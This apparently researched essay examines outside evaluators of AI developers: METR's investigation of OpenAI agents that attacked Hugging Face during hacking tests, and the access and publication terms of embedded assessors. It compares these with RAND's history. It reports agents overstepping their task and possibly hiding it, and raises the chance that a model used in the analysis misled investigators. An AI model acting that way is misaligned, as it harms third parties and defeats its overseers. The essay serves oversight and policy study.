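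In July, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits, to investigate on its premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation.

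OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had and whether they tried to hide what they were doing. The questions did not cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. According to The Decoder, METR had wanted a full investigation of such an incident to cover both, and had said this could take weeks or months.

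The investigators' first visit lasted two days. OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. After the investigators noted gaps in their draft reports, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a much broader set. In all, they spent six days on site, reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had withdrawn from its own researchers too.

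The investigators therefore did not need the model, much as RAND did not need uranium, but they did need the transcripts, because nobody outside OpenAI could have worked out from public information how the agents reasoned. An institute with no access could still analyse what METR published, but it would have to trust METR's reading of the evidence.

The investigation also gives some support to Wallsten's worry about goodwill. METR admitted knowing that its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. This affected its judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, though it stood by its main conclusions. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it depended on OpenAI's invitation.

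The investigation also depended on OpenAI's products. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the analysis, using about $400,000 of free computing credits. Some of the agents under investigation had been running on the same model. METR found errors in the model's analysis and could not rule out that it had deliberately misled the investigators.

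### The September pledges

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outsiders much more access. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes his commitment to "ongoing, employee-like access to a team of embedded third-party evaluators". The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge.

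On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a METR team had started work. Reuters reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

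OpenAI named four outside assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a narrower task:

- Apollo Research will put six people inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors, as it explains in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
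- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, and will set its own priorities within that run.
- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that their access fell short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, agreed. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

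This access is less than an employee has, as the critics say, but it is clearly better than in the August investigation, which lasted six days and excluded training. Apollo will examine whether training rewards models for undermining their controls, and METR will be able to run earlier versions of the model it studies.

### Who controls what evaluators publish

| | METR at OpenAI, August 2026 | METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Apollo at OpenAI, announced November 2026 |
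|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Three people, including one from Redwood | Six people | Six people |
| Time | Six days | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months |
| Scope | Seven agreed questions | Risks, incidents and company practices | Agreed claims, models and periods |
| Developer's power over the text | Could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms | Can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings | Can ask to redact confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
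| Evaluator's protection | Could state whether redactions left out anything important | Can publicly question redactions | Can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

These terms partly reflect hard bargaining. Shortly before the October announcement, Reuters reported that both developers were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. One person familiar with the talks said Anthropic became more open as they went on.

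Anthropic ties the right to publish to the level of access. It plans three tiers, and METR is in the highest. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, is in the lowest and needs approval to publish. Anthropic may be more cautious with SecureBio because it is a newer partner, but a careless report on this subject could also do real harm.

Anthropic says it keeps some information private because it could help malicious people, and some because it is commercially sensitive. Secrecy is easy to defend when a finding would help someone build a weapon. It is harder to defend for trade secrets, because readers may need them to judge a model's risks. In August, METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, to protect its intellectual property, and METR had to paraphrase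 some of the others.

RAND also accepted secrecy in return for access, but the public waited much longer for its evidence. METR published its findings about six weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, while outsiders may have waited twelve years for the details of RAND's air base study. METR can also complain publicly about a redaction, but a RAND analyst who said the Air Force was hiding something important from the public would have been taking a much bigger risk.

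RAND's secret reports could reach people with power over the officers it criticised, which is how Wohlstetter got around LeMay. An AI evaluator who can show the full evidence only to the developer has nobody higher to appeal to. A new institute could ask for the right to share unredacted findings with a government body, which might help it more than publishing a few extra paragraphs.

Zaidi and Dafoe, whose work Hatz describes, concluded from the early nuclear period that secrecy can also severely damage an organisation's deliberations and the trust that cooperation requires. The isolation of RAND's physicists behind their "glass curtain" is an example.

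Apollo will work under a similar restriction. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest others, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If anyone else approaches the team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

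These rules may protect real secrets, but they make it hard to learn anything by chance. Andrew Marshall found out that the hydrogen bomb was close because his friend Kahn told him. An OpenAI employee with a similar worry might now keep quiet. By October OpenAI had dismissed three employees who, it said, had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. One of the two said his former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If that is true, evaluators who depend on interviews will learn less.

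### Are the evaluators independent?

Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. An accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to give up the audit. The comparison with banking also fails, because a bank cannot make its supervisors leave.

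METR criticised Anthropic's risk report in May, and Anthropic gave it much wider access in October, so at least once METR kept its place after an unwelcome finding. But Anthropic chose METR and can choose someone else, and METR has admitted thinking about how developers might react to what it writes. METR has shown some independence of conclusions, in the sense used for RAND, but it has very little to protect that independence if Anthropic changes its mind.

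Evaluators that sell other services to a developer have more to lose if they displease it. RAND left Douglas Aircraft over a similar conflict of interest. Anthropic is paying Accenture, a consulting company, to assess its models, and the two already run a joint business group, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody with significant other business with a developer should evaluate its models.

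### How much time a new institute might have

RAND started work in 1946, and its methods became established in the Pentagon about fifteen years later. The table shows when an institute founded in 2027 would reach the same milestones if it developed at the same speed.

| Years after founding | RAND's position | Equivalent year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Paxson's bomber study, which the Air Force disliked (1949) | 2030 |
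| 6 | Briefings on the hydrogen bomb (1952) | 2033 |
| 8 | Full air base study and Augenstein's missile report (1954) | 2035 |
| 15 | Systems analysis in McNamara's Pentagon (1961) | 2042 |

Forecasts of when AI will match people at most intellectual work range from a few years to several decades. If it happens in 2030, an institute as slow as RAND would have produced little except a failed study, but it would have time to make mistakes and learn from them, as RAND did, if AI takes until the 2040s.

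RAND's individual studies were much quicker than its rise to influence. It could complete the hydrogen bomb study in one winter because it had already spent five years hiring staff and gaining the Air Force's trust. A new institute could save some of that time by recruiting people who already know the field. AI might help too. METR thought its August investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI agents, although the agents made mistakes a careful person would have avoided.

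The philosopher Toby Ord, in work that Hatz reviews, argues against proposals to leave most safety work until powerful AI is close, when researchers will know more about what it looks like. Soviet spies got past the Manhattan Project's security, and Ord expects the key ideas behind powerful AI to leak in the same way. A leading developer would then have rivals close behind it and very little time to work on safety. This is a good reason to start early, though not necessarily by founding an institute.

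A new institute could also miss the most important decisions. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, governments seriously considered radical plans for controlling atomic energy between 1944 and 1951, including a proposal to hand dangerous nuclear work to an international body. RAND's best-known strategic studies came too late to help anyone avoid an arms race, though they helped the United States live with one. The economist Steven Callander, whom Wallsten cites, describes a similar problem in regulation. Policymakers need time to understand a new industry, and the industry uses that time to gain political power.

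### What governments are already asking for

Many officials would ask an AI safety institute founded now for help from the start. In September 2026 six large technology companies signed an accord at the White House, promising to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, has begun investigating the industry. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the attack on Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

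This demand is mostly for facts about particular companies and assurance that somebody is checking them. The White House accord is voluntary, and it was a sign that no federal regulation would follow for now. An institute that offered to inspect developers would join METR, Apollo and others in a field that governments and companies have already noticed.

There is less sign that anyone is commissioning the slower research that would make those inspections more reliable. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very hard to make test results mean much outside the test setting. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford University, said that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems well, and that the task gets harder when many agents act together. An institute with steady funding could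 spend years on this problem, starting with models that anyone can download. It would eventually need developers' help to test whether its methods worked on the strongest models.
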